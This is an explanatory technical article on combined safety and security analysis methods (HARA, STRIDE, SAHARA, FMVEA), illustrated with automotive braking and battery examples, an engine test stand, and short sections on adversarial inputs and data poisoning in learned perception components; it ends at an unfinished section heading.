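# SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS: Combined Safety and Security Analysis for Systems with Machine Learning

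## Hazards, threats and the older techniques that the three methods join

Safety engineering keeps technical systems from injuring people through faults and mistakes, while security engineering protects systems from people who mean to misuse them. An analysis that covers both kinds of problem together is called co-analysis, and CHASSIS (2012), FMVEA (2014) and SAHARA (2015) are three early methods for it. All three consist mostly of existing safety engineering techniques, extended to cover attacks.

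### Three terms and one braking system

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera films the road, software detects pedestrians and vehicles in the images, and a brake controller applies the brakes when a collision is close. These parts exchange messages over the car's internal network.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident. A car heading for a pedestrian while its braking system does nothing is a hazard. Nobody is hurt yet, and the driver may still stop in time. A threat is a potential cause of harm from someone's deliberate action. For example, a person with access to the car's network could send forged messages that report an empty road. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, such as a brake controller that accepts any well-formed message without checking who sent it.

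A joint analysis is possible because the forged message and a broken camera lead to the same hazard. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) traces the opposite case, in which an attacker forges brake messages, the car brakes fully without reason at high speed, and another vehicle collides with it.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely. The car safety standard ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctions, defining a hazard as "a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behavior of the item", where the item is the vehicle function under study (quoted in Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020, *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*). On the security side, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues concede in *Threat Modeling* that even "threat" is open to interpretation.

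### Rating a hazard with HARA

Hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA, is the ISO 26262 method for finding and rating hazards. Analysts first describe what the function should do, then list the malfunctions that could make the vehicle dangerous. Next they place each hazard in a driving situation, because the situation affects how dangerous the hazard is. Unwanted acceleration, for example, is more dangerous at a junction full of pedestrians than on an open, straight road. Analysts call each pair of hazard and situation a hazardous event and give it three ratings.

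| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
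| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure is the likelihood that the vehicle is in the driving situation, and does not include the likelihood of the fault. Controllability is the ability of the driver, or of someone else nearby, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Becker and colleagues suggest that C2 could mean that 90 to 99 percent of drivers can avoid the harm, and C3 that fewer than 90 percent can.

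The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). ISO 26262 has a matrix for this, but Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives the shortcut of adding the three class numbers instead.

- S + E + C = 7 gives ASIL A
- S + E + C = 8 gives ASIL B
- S + E + C = 9 gives ASIL C
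- S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D

A sum of 6 or less, or a zero in any of the three ratings, gives "QM" (quality management), which means that ordinary engineering practice is enough. This shortcut agrees with the standard's matrix, which Becker and colleagues reprint, for all 36 combinations of non-zero classes. Half of the combinations are QM, eight are A, six are B, three are C and one is D.

In the braking example, the hazard is that the system fails to brake for a pedestrian on a city street. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models carry out HARA, includes a set of simple rules for comparison, under which any event that involves a pedestrian gets S3 and any event on an urban road starts at E4. C2 is reasonable for controllability if the driver is attentive and the brake pedal still works. The sum is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which gives ASIL C. Becker and colleagues also arrived at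 ASIL C for a loss of braking in the emergency braking system of a city bus. Without the attentive driver, controllability worsens to C3, the sum rises to 10 and the rating becomes ASIL D. Schildbach expects this shift in highly automated vehicles, whose occupants may be unable to take over.

Choosing the classes is harder than adding them up. In the *SAFARI* comparison, the fixed rules did better than 12 of 18 language-model configurations at rating severity but worse than all 18 at rating exposure, so the E4 above is only a rough starting value. Human judgement varies too. An industry guideline that Becker and colleagues compared with their results gives a range from QM to ASIL D for insufficient braking in cars. Analysts can also lower a rating unintentionally by describing the situation in so much detail (a pedestrian, at dusk, in fog, on a wet bend) that it rarely occurs.

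The ASIL determines how much rigour developers must apply. They write a safety goal for each hazard, for example "prevent loss of braking", and the goal and all the requirements under it inherit the hazard's ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives an example from the standard's part on software. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism for handling errors is graceful degradation, in which the system keeps working in a reduced form. ASIL D also calls for independent parallel redundancy. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that inflates without cause under ASIL D, failed brake lights under B and the loss of both rear lights under A.

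This scheme does not account for an attacker. In particular, exposure measures how often a driving situation occurs, but an attacker can wait for the worst situation.

### One row of an FMEA

HARA works at the level of the whole vehicle and needs no knowledge of its parts. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, runs the other way, from the parts up. The team takes each component in turn and works out how it can fail and what follows. A failure mode is the manner in which a component fails. For the braking system, one row might look like this (the entries and numbers are illustrative):

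| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward camera | Picture freezes | Water in the connector | Software misses a pedestrian; car does not brake | 10 | 3 | 4 |

Each number runs from 1 to 10, and a high number for detection means that the team would probably not notice the failure in time. The traditional way to rank the rows is the risk priority number:

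risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Here it is 10 × 3 × 4 = 120. The formula can give the same score to failures that need different priorities. A dashboard lamp that often flickers might score 3 × 8 × 5, which is also 120, but it should not have the same priority as a car that does not stop for people. The American industry group AIAG (2008) suggested in its FMEA manual that teams should not use the number as their primary means of assessing risk. Its joint handbook with the German car industry association VDA, which AIAG (2019) announced, replaced the number with "action priority", a table lookup that gives most weight to severity. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) still mentions the old number as an example of a quantitative assessment.

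An FMEA row suits software less well than it suits a camera. Software does not wear out, and VDA notes that no reliable failure probabilities exist for it, so the team has to fill in the occurrence column by judgement. VDA also points out that an FMEA covers only the functions and states known to the team at the time of the analysis.

### Guidewords

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is disciplined brainstorming. The team writes down what each function should do, then applies a fixed list of prompts, called guidewords, to suggest how the function may deviate. The HAZOP standard has eleven suggested guidewords, which analysts may adapt. Becker and colleagues used seven: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, when not requested, and locked or stuck.

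A team might apply some of these to the function "brake when a pedestrian is in the path". "Loss of function" could mean that the car does not brake at all, "less than intended" that it brakes too weakly to stop in time, and "when not requested" that it brakes hard on an empty road, where the car behind may run into it. "Incorrect direction" has no sensible meaning here, so the team skips it. The procedure is useful mainly because it is routine, and nobody needs inspiration to think of the empty road. Becker and colleagues found 25 malfunctions from six functions for the emergency braking system of their bus, and 235 malfunctions from 55 functions across nine driver assistance systems.

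HAZOP identifies deviations and their consequences but does not rate risk, and according to VDA it is weak at finding problems that arise from the interaction of several components. But its guidewords apply regardless of cause, so "when not requested" can describe a deviation caused by a forged message as well as one caused by a faulty sensor.

### STRIDE

Security engineers have their own prompts, including STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials form its name. Microsoft uses it to find design flaws in software. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams do this, published the chart that the company used to teach it. He reports that the teams used to brainstorm freely and that some structure worked much better. Each kind of threat violates one security property. The examples in the last column apply the list to the braking system.

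| Threat | Property violated | Example in the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A device on the car's network poses as the camera |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the braking software |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A mechanic changes a brake setting and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider copies stored camera pictures |
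| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages keeps a warning from reaching the brakes |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An entertainment app gains the right to send brake commands |

To use the list, analysts draw the system as a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, then check each element for the threats that apply to it. Hernan and colleagues check processes for all six threats; data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and outside parties for spoofing and repudiation. They acknowledge that components that are each immune to spoofing may be open to it when combined into a larger system, and that the method cannot prove the larger system is immune.

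### Why the two fields were apart

Safety and security developed with separate standards, regulators and professional cultures. They also have different aims. According to *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013), safety protects the environment from the system, while security protects the system from the environment. Treating them separately was tolerable while control systems ran on special-purpose hardware with no outside connection. By 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues called that isolation "often a myth", because builders of safety systems had come to use ordinary computers, network equipment and communication protocols. Outside connections change which flaws matter for safety. A safety engineer may consider a flaw negligible if it has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random, but Hernan and colleagues argue that an attacker can create the conditions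 that trigger it. Separate teams can also undo each other's work. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, gives the example of encryption, which protects a message but also delays it, possibly for longer than safety allows. The later a project discovers such a conflict, the more work it has to repeat. Their review found 33 publications with combined analyses from 2012 to 2017, with two in 2012 and eleven in 2017.

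### Components that learn from data

In a modern car, the braking system's software for detecting pedestrians is typically a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The developers collect many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels well enough. Such a component can go wrong in at least three ways that matter here.

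The first is ordinary error. For example, a model fails to detect a pedestrian crossing at dusk in a rain cape because few people in its training images looked like that. Nobody intended the error, and every part works as designed. In cars, such cases fall under a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". VDA lists insufficient training data and unknown boundary conditions among the causes.

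An adversarial input is an input designed to make a learned component err. An attacker might print a pattern on a jacket so that the model overlooks the wearer. The attacker never touches the car or its network, and checking the sender of every message does not help, because the false report comes from the genuine camera software.

Data poisoning means changing the training data so that the trained model produces wrong outputs. Suppose someone adds pictures of people with a certain red bag to the training data for a car's pedestrian detector and labels them "no pedestrian". The model may then pass every test on ordinary pictures and fail only when the red bag appears. The attacker finishes before the car leaves the factory, perhaps years before anyone is hurt.

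Each of these leads to the hazard rated ASIL C above, a car that does not brake for a pedestrian. This can happen even when no part of the car is broken.

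## How SAHARA rates security threats and passes them to the hazard analysis

SAHARA (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment) extends HARA, the car industry's method for rating hazards, to deliberate attacks. In *SAHARA*, Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) combined HARA with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. A team using the method looks for threats with STRIDE, then rates each one much as HARA rates a hazard. Kemmann and Trapp's *SAHARA* describes an unrelated hazard analysis method with the same name.

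### The five steps

Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, divide the method into five steps.

1. The team carries out an ordinary HARA. Each hazard gets an ASIL, a safety goal and a safe state, which is a condition the system can retreat to when something goes wrong.
2. The team uses STRIDE to model the ways in which someone could attack the system.
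3. Each threat gets three ratings: the resources an attacker needs (R), the know-how an attacker needs (K) and the criticality of the threat (T).
4. The three ratings together determine the threat's security level, or SecL.
5. Threats with a T above 2, which may violate a safety goal, go on to further safety analysis.

According to Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, SAHARA needs only a functional decomposition to start, which is a diagram that breaks down what the system does into smaller functions. *Embedded Policing and Policy Enforcement based Security* (2020) identifies the published use case as a battery management system, the electronics that supervise the large battery of an electric or hybrid car. The system's main function is to keep the battery within safe limits. Smaller functions might include measuring cell temperature, controlling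 charging and disconnecting the battery in an emergency.

The team then asks what spoofing, tampering and the other four kinds of threat would mean for each function. The quality of the resulting list depends heavily on the team, because the method gives little guidance on where in the system to look for threats.

### Resources, know-how and criticality

Chockalingam and colleagues classify SAHARA as HARA plus a variation of HARA for security, and the two rating schemes are similar. Both combine three ratings into one level, and SAHARA's criticality corresponds roughly to HARA's severity. SAHARA uses resources and know-how in place of likelihood, because a team designing a new car has no statistics on how often people will attack it. An attack that requires a laboratory and inside knowledge counts as less likely than one anybody could carry out with a coin, so a high R or K lowers the SecL,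 while a high T raises it.

The classes and the matrix below are illustrative. Anyone rating a real vehicle should take both from Macher and colleagues' paper.

| Level | Resources (R) | Know-how (K) | Criticality (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or everyday objects | None | No effect that matters |
| 1 | Ordinary tools and gadgets | General technical knowledge | Nuisance or reduced service |
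| 2 | Specialised electronics, such as a device that reads network traffic | Detailed knowledge of this system | Loss of money, goods or privacy |
| 3 | Advanced equipment, such as a simulator of the car's network | (no such class) | Possible injury or death |

In this version resources and know-how count equally, so the matrix only needs their sum.

| R + K | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
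| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a T of 1 or more, the SecL is T + 2 − (R + K), kept between 0 and 4. The one exception is the bottom right corner of the matrix, which has a 1 where the formula would give 0, so that a threat to somebody's life does not drop out of the analysis just because it is difficult to carry out.

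Macher and colleagues intend the rating to help teams decide how many countermeasures to consider. Later papers differ on how much it helps. *Embedded Policing and Policy Enforcement based Security* describes SAHARA as a way to determine appropriate countermeasures, while *strideSEA* (2025), which presents another evaluation method built on STRIDE, criticizes SAHARA's impact analysis as qualitative and says it does not lead to any recommended security controls. Both descriptions can be right, because a team can use the level to judge how much protection a function needs and still have to choose between, for example, locking the diagnostic socket and checking the sender of each message.

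Reviewers also disagree about whether SAHARA analyses risk. Chockalingam and colleagues say it identifies risks but does not analyse them. However, their definition of risk analysis includes estimating the level of risk, and their list of SAHARA's steps includes the SecL. Cioroaica and colleagues count SAHARA among the methods that provide a risk rating, which fits the steps better.

A more serious weakness is that SAHARA does not rate motive, so the difficulty of an attack is only a rough substitute for its probability. Many easy attacks never happen because nobody gains from them. The European research project EVITA, which developed a separate method for rating attacks on cars, began with possible motives. Abouelnaga and Jakobs report that these included insurance fraud, gaining a reputation as a hacker and wanting to turn all the traffic lights green.

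Macher and colleagues later turned to DREAD (damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability), another scheme from software security. Cioroaica and colleagues report that Macher's group recommended it in place of STRIDE for distributed systems. *strideSEA* describes the change as an extension of SAHARA that ranks threats by risk level. The second description is easier to make sense of, because DREAD scores threats rather than sorting them into kinds as STRIDE does.

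### A false temperature reading

Suppose a car's battery temperature readings travel over a network that other devices can reach. Someone hides a small device in the car to imitate the temperature sensor. When the device reports an overheated cell, the battery management system disconnects the battery, as designed, and the car loses drive power.

The table rates this threat with the illustrative scales, next to two less dramatic ones.

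| Threat | Kind | R | K | T | SecL | Goes to HARA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by interrupts the charging overnight | Denial of service | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | No |
| A thief copies charging records to learn when the owner is away | Information disclosure | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| A hidden device reports an overheated cell | Spoofing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

The charger prank has a higher SecL than the false temperature reading, which could kill someone, because anybody can carry out the prank. But only the false temperature reading goes on to the safety analysis, since T alone determines which threats are passed on. A team that worked through its threats from the highest SecL down would reach the false temperature reading late.

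In HARA, the threat becomes a hazard, "the car suddenly loses drive power", and the team rates it in different driving situations. In slow city traffic, the car rolls to a stop and another vehicle may hit it from behind. Reasonable ratings are S1 for severity, E4 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which add up to 7 and give ASIL A. Losing power while overtaking, with an oncoming car close ahead, is much worse but also rarer. Ratings of S3, E2 and C3 add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. A safety goal that covers both events, such as "prevent unintended disconnection while driving", takes the higher rating, ASIL B.

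An ordinary HARA would probably have found this hazard, because a faulty sensor can also report heat that is not there. The threat adds a cause to a hazard already on the list. An attack adds a new hazard only if it does something that faults hardly ever do, such as disconnecting the batteries of thousands of cars in one city within the same minute. The number of hazards SAHARA adds to a HARA therefore depends a good deal on whether the team counts a new cause as a new hazard.

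The threat now has two levels, SecL 1 and ASIL B. Cioroaica and colleagues describe the SecL as aligned with the ASIL, but the two levels measure different things, since the difficulty of an attack lowers the SecL and has no effect on the ASIL. The two levels also need different remedies. A second temperature sensor is a sensible response to the ASIL because two sensors rarely fail in the same way at the same time, but it does little against a device that can imitate both sensors.

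The SecL can change even if the car does not. If someone starts selling a ready-made plug-in device for this attack, the buyer needs no special knowledge and only an ordinary gadget, so R falls from 2 to 1, K falls from 2 to 0 and the SecL rises from 1 to 4. This matters because an automotive system usually has a life cycle of 10 to 20 years or more, according to *ACTISM* (2024). That paper also warns of attacks that nobody anticipated in the first assessment and proposes a security model that teams keep updating. The five steps of SAHARA describe a single pass during development, so a team would have to decide when to repeat the rating.

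### The merger runs one way

Chockalingam and colleagues call SAHARA sequential because the safety assessment comes first and the security assessment follows. Threats then pass into the safety analysis, but no step uses hazards to search for more threats. The safety goals from the first HARA help the team decide which threats are critical, but only after the threats have been listed.

A team could also use its hazards to find threats. Once it knows that losing drive power while overtaking is dangerous, it can ask who might cause that and how. An attacker could do it with the false temperature reading or, if the car is built to disconnect its battery after a collision, with a forged crash signal. The crash signal probably comes from the airbag controller, which may lie outside the system under analysis. The team could also find the forged signal with STRIDE, if someone thought to apply it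 to the right function, but starting from the hazard is more direct.

In 2019, engineers at Bosch proposed a method that works in this direction. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) describes how the Bosch method derives parts of the threat analysis from the results of a HARA. The paper's own method follows the same order, with security work starting after the safety analysis is finished. A search that starts only from hazards will miss the thief who copies the charging records, because that theft is not linked to any hazard. Searching in both directions would cover more than either search alone, but would take more work.

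The one-way handover can also miss hazards that the countermeasures themselves create. Fockel, Schubert and colleagues call for methods that identify conflicts and synergies between safety and security in *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*. In the battery example, the team might decide that the battery management system should ignore any temperature reading that fails a security check. If the check wrongly rejects a genuine warning, the battery stays connected while it overheats. To catch this, the team has to repeat HARA with the countermeasure included, which the five steps do not require.

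### Exposure when the attacker chooses the moment

The ASIL B for the false temperature reading is based on the assumption that the failure is independent of where the car is, which is true of faults but not necessarily of attacks. A sensor fault is unlikely to coincide with a rare situation, so HARA correctly assigns a low exposure class.

If the hidden device's network also carries the car's speed and the state of the indicators, the device can wait until the car is travelling fast with the indicator on to overtake, and only then report the overheated cell. The situation is as rare as before, but the attack now always happens during it, so the appropriate exposure class is closer to E4 than to E2.

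- With a random fault, S3 + E2 + C3 = 8, which gives ASIL B.
- With an attacker who waits, S3 + E4 + C3 = 10, which gives ASIL D.

The event in city traffic stays at ASIL A because its exposure was already E4. The safety goal that covers both events rises from ASIL B to ASIL D.

Each step up in exposure class adds one point to the sum, so the rating can rise more when the situation is rarer. The table compares the usual ratings of the 36 combinations of classes with their ratings if every exposure becomes E4.

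| Rating | Combinations with the usual exposure | Combinations with E4 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| QM | 18 | 4 |
| ASIL A | 8 | 8 |
| ASIL B | 6 | 12 |
| ASIL C | 3 | 8 |
| ASIL D | 1 | 4 |

Fourteen of the 18 combinations that need only ordinary quality management would get an ASIL. These figures count matrix cells and don't measure how common each combination is in real projects. Still, a team that keeps the usual exposure classes will underrate some threats, and the worst errors will be in rare and deadly situations, which an attacker who wants to do harm would choose.

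Setting every exposure to E4 would rate some threats too high, though, because not all attackers can choose when their attack takes effect. Someone who floods the network from a distance may not know what the car is doing, so the usual exposure class is about right for that attack. Building a device that waits for an overtaking manoeuvre also takes more skill than building one that acts at random, and the know-how rating should reflect that. A reasonable rule would be to raise exposure only as far as the attacker can control or recognise the situation, and to record the reason.

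A higher ASIL is also a doubtful response to an attack. Moving from B to D could require developers to add redundant hardware, which costs money and may not stop a forged message. An alternative is to keep the HARA rating for faults and rate the attack separately, without considering exposure (how often the driving situation occurs). EVITA did this before SAHARA existed. Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that EVITA combines the severity of an attack with its feasibility and, where people could get hurt, adds the driver's ability to control the outcome.

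EVITA also has a severity class that HARA lacks, for life-threatening or fatal injuries involving several vehicles. HARA's highest class is S3, no matter how many cars lose power. This rarely matters for random faults, but an attacker who finds a weakness in one car can often exploit it in every car of the same model.

An attack can change the controllability rating too. Analysts doing a HARA usually assume that the driver gets some warning, but an attacker who also blanks the dashboard removes that warning. In the city traffic example, a change from C2 to C3 raises the sum from 7 to 8 and the rating from ASIL A to ASIL B.

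### SAHARA beside ISO/SAE 21434

When SAHARA appeared, the car industry had no common standard for security analysis. ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, provided one and defines a process called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The standard replaced an earlier document, SAE J3061, which *Embedded Policing and Policy Enforcement based Security* describes as building on HARA, much as SAHARA does.

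A TARA starts with assets, which are anything of value in the vehicle, such as a control unit or the messages it receives. The team identifies the damage that would result if an asset lost a property such as integrity or availability, and the threats that could cause this. The team then rates the impact, traces the paths an attacker could take, rates how feasible each path is, and combines the impact and feasibility ratings into a risk value. SAHARA considers some of the same factors.

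| | SAHARA | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One rating for criticality | Separate ratings for safety, financial, operational and privacy impact, from negligible to severe |
| Difficulty of the attack | Resources and know-how | Attack feasibility, from very low to high |
| Result | SecL, plus an ASIL for safety-critical threats | Risk value from 1 to 5 |
| Link to safety | Sends critical threats to the safety analysis | Takes the safety impact rating from ISO 26262 |

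The risk value in a TARA depends only on impact and feasibility. The frequency of the driving situation is not a separate input, so the difficulty with exposure largely disappears. A TARA takes the safety impact from ISO 26262, whereas SAHARA passes threats to the ISO 26262 hazard analysis. A TARA does not produce an ASIL for the attack, so a project that follows ISO/SAE 21434 still needs a way to tell its safety engineers about threats that concern them.

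The standard describes what a team has to do but leaves much of the method open, including what the rating values mean. One way it permits teams to rate feasibility is attack potential, which adds up five factors. Three of these cover two of SAHARA's ratings in finer detail. Equipment corresponds to resources, while the attacker's expertise and knowledge of the particular item together correspond to know-how. The other two factors, the time an attack takes and the window of opportunity, have no counterpart in SAHARA.

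The hidden device might score as follows before and after someone starts selling a ready-made version. The point values are from EVITA, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs reproduce, and the class in each row is again illustrative.

| Factor | Built from scratch | Bought ready-made |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 (up to a month) | 0 (up to a day) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 0 (layman) |
| Knowledge of the system | 7 (internal to the manufacturer) | 0 (public) |
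| Window of opportunity | 1 (access for up to a day) | 1 (access for up to a day) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Sum | 22 | 5 |

In EVITA, a sum from 20 to 24 gives a feasibility of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a sum below 10 gives a 5. The SecL also rose, from 1 to 4, so for this threat SAHARA's coarser scale gives much the same result with less effort. EVITA's finer scale makes the reasons for the result clearer. In the second column, the only obstacles left are buying the device and getting into the car, which suggests protecting the places where someone could plug it in.

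TARA also includes a step for tracing attack paths, whereas SAHARA rates the threat as a whole. This step often uses an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that lead to it. *ACTISM* criticises an earlier study for using STRIDE and SAHARA without modelling the attacks themselves. Without attack paths, it is hard to tell which single countermeasure would block the most threats.

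There is little evidence that carmakers use SAHARA today. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, writes that manufacturers concentrate on the standards and on the United Nations regulations on vehicle security and software updates, and lists SAHARA among the additional techniques they "might use". He also notes that organisations rarely share their threat models, partly for fear of helping attackers, so some carmakers may use SAHARA without disclosing it. VDA's November 2025 guide covers 15 methods for analysing the risks of vehicle software. It has separate chapters on HARA and TARA but none on SAHARA, though it tells teams to consider the results of both HARA and TARA in later analyses.

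STRIDE, one of the two methods that SAHARA combines, is still in regular use, at least in research. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) uses STRIDE inside a TARA and connects it to CAPEC, a public catalogue of known attack patterns, so that a team can move from a kind of threat to specific ways of carrying it out. Such a catalogue could also help teams that use SAHARA, because they have to come up with attacks unaided.

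## How FMVEA puts failures and attacks in one table

FMEA lists how each component can fail and what effects follow. FMVEA (failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis) extends it to deliberate attacks. *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, 2014) keeps the FMEA table and adds separate rows for attacks. A broken sensor and an attacker impersonating that sensor can therefore appear in neighbouring rows with the same effect and severity. SAHARA, by contrast, rates threats in a separate scheme and passes only the critical ones to the hazard analysis.

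### Two parallel chains

An FMEA row records a chain of cause and effect. FMVEA adds a second chain for attacks, and most steps in this chain closely match steps in the first.

| Failure | Attack | What the team asks |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | Vulnerability | Why is this possible? |
| Random event | Threat agent | What or who sets it off? |
| Failure mode | Threat mode | In what manner does the component, or its security, fail? |
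| Failure effect | Threat effect | What happens to the system's operation, function or status? |
| Failure probability | Attack probability | How likely is it? |

A threat agent is the person who tries to exploit a vulnerability. An ordinary FMEA has no column for the random event that makes a part fail, because such an event, unlike an attacker, has no aims or skills to record. Schmittner and colleagues list hackers, computer criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders, each with typical aims. They treat the risk from a vulnerability as negligible if there is nobody to exploit it.

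The threat modes come from STRIDE, and each one names the security property that an attack violates, such as integrity. The threat effect is what the system loses as a result, which may be reliability, availability, maintainability or safety. The same threat mode can have different effects depending on what the system is doing, so the FMVEA table has a column for the system's status. For example, jamming a factory robot's radio link may only cause a delay while the robot is parked but could cause a collision while it is moving.

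Chockalingam and colleagues break the procedure into eight steps. The team lists the system's components, picks one, identifies its failure modes and threat modes, works out the effect of each, rates the severity, looks for causes (for attacks, vulnerabilities and threat agents), rates the probability, and multiplies severity by probability to get a risk number. This order suits attacks because the team can judge how bad a spoofed sensor would be before knowing how anyone might spoof it. Early in a design, the team can go through the six kinds of threat even if there is no software yet to search for vulnerabilities.

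The team splits only the search for modes between safety and security. It looks at effects and causes together, because a system's safety properties can change its security risks and vice versa. For example, a diagnostic port that accepts any command is a vulnerability, and it also lets a technician's typing error through. Failures and attacks share a severity scale but not a probability scale, because a failure rate describes the hardware or software, while the success of an attack depends largely on who is attacking.

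Chockalingam and colleagues class FMVEA as non-sequential because neither the safety assessment nor the security assessment has to come first. They credit it with identifying and analysing risks but not with evaluating them, that is, comparing each one with a criterion for acceptable risk.

### Four ratings for an attack

Hardware failure rates are often well known, but there are few statistics on attacks against industrial systems. Schmittner and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of an attack from four ratings.

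| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Opportunity target | Mildly interested | Main target |
| Capabilities | Low | Medium | High |
| Reachability | No network | Private network | Public network |
| Unusualness | Restricted | Commercially available | Standard |

FMVEA describes the attacker by motivation and capabilities, and calls their sum the threat properties. A motivation of 1 means the attacker will take any available target, and a 3 means they are targeting this system specifically. Capabilities cover money, knowledge and other resources.

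System susceptibility is the sum of two scores, reachability and unusualness. A system gets a 3 for reachability if it is directly connected to the internet, where search engines for industrial equipment can find it, and a 2 if it can only be reached through another network. Despite its name, the unusualness score is highest for the most common systems, on the reasoning that attackers know less about rare equipment and have to work harder to find its flaws.

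attack probability = motivation + capabilities + reachability + unusualness

Each pair adds up to between 2 and 6, so the total ranges from 4 to 12. The total is a score, not a probability, despite its name. It includes the attacker's motivation, which SAHARA leaves out.

Because FMVEA adds the ratings, a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. A determined and well-equipped attacker (3 + 3) facing an isolated system built from restricted parts (1 + 1) gives a total of 8, and so does an unskilled passer-by (1 + 1) facing a standard system on the public internet (3 + 3). A password and a routine software update might stop the passer-by but would hardly hinder the determined attacker. Of the 81 possible combinations of ratings, 19 add up to 8, so a team that records only the total loses much of the information in the individual ratings.

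### An impostor in an engine test stand

Schmittner and colleagues tried the method on an engine test stand in an industrial plant. Measurement devices collect data from the engine, an operator panel next to the stand displays the data and configures the devices, and a remote maintenance system checks the devices' condition over a GSM mobile connection. Measurements and configuration settings are supposed to be accessible only on site.

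The analysis begins with the measurement device, which performs nine of the system's 13 functions. For this device, "spoofing" in STRIDE means that an attacker poses as the device when other parts of the system try to communicate with it. The published excerpt of the table has four rows for this threat mode.

| Row | What the impostor does | Connection | Severity | System susceptibility | Total for insider | Total for hacker |
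|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends false measurements | Internal | Critical | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | Sends false data on the device's condition | Mobile | Marginal | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | Captures login details | Mobile | Insignificant | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | Intercepts configuration changes | Internal | Catastrophic | 4 | 8 | 7 |

The paper's prose assigns the mobile connection to rows 1 and 2, but its table assigns it to rows 2 and 3. The table makes more sense, because the maintenance system is the part that logs in remotely and reads the device's condition.

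In row 4, an operator changes the configuration of the measurement devices. The attacker intercepts the change on its way to one device and sends back a confirmation, so the panel shows that everything is in order even though the devices now have different configurations. The stand can tilt an engine to test its lubrication in curves. If one device is running a different measuring cycle during a tilt, the conflicting commands could destroy both the engine and the stand, so the severity is catastrophic.

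The internal connection is a private network (2) made of commercially available parts (2), which gives a system susceptibility of 4. The insider is mainly targeting this system (3) but has low capabilities (1), which adds 4 for a total of 8. The hacker is an opportunist (1) with medium capabilities (2), which adds 3 to the same susceptibility for a total of 7.

The published table gives the severities as words, so a team that wants the risk number described by Chockalingam and colleagues has to assign numbers to them. If insignificant is 1 and catastrophic is 4, the insider's risk numbers for rows 1 to 4 are 24, 18, 9 and 32. Sorting the rows by severity alone would give the same order, because the severities differ by a factor of up to four, while the attack scores, which combine the four ratings, are all 8 or 9.

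The scores for the two attackers are also odd. The attack in row 2 requires imitating a mobile base station. The paper says that insiders may have no hacking experience, yet the insider scores 9 for this attack and the hacker 8, because strong motivation makes up for missing skill. The attack in row 4 requires physical access to the device or its cable. The paper lists easy access as a characteristic of insiders, but FMVEA rates reachability as a property of the system, so the hacker gets the same 2 as the insider. A team could fix this by rating reachability separately for each attacker. If the hacker got a 1 for reachability, their total in row 4 would fall from 7 to 6.

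All four published rows describe attacks. Suppose we add a failure row in which a worn memory cell keeps a measurement device from storing a new configuration, although the device confirms the change. The effect and severity are the same as in row 4. An engineer who saw only the failure might have the panel read the configuration back from the device and compare it with the intended one. This would catch the worn memory cell but not the impostor in row 4, who can return the expected values. Seeing both rows in one table gives the team a reason to choose a check that also proves which device is answering.

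### Attacks in several steps, and attackers who are not people

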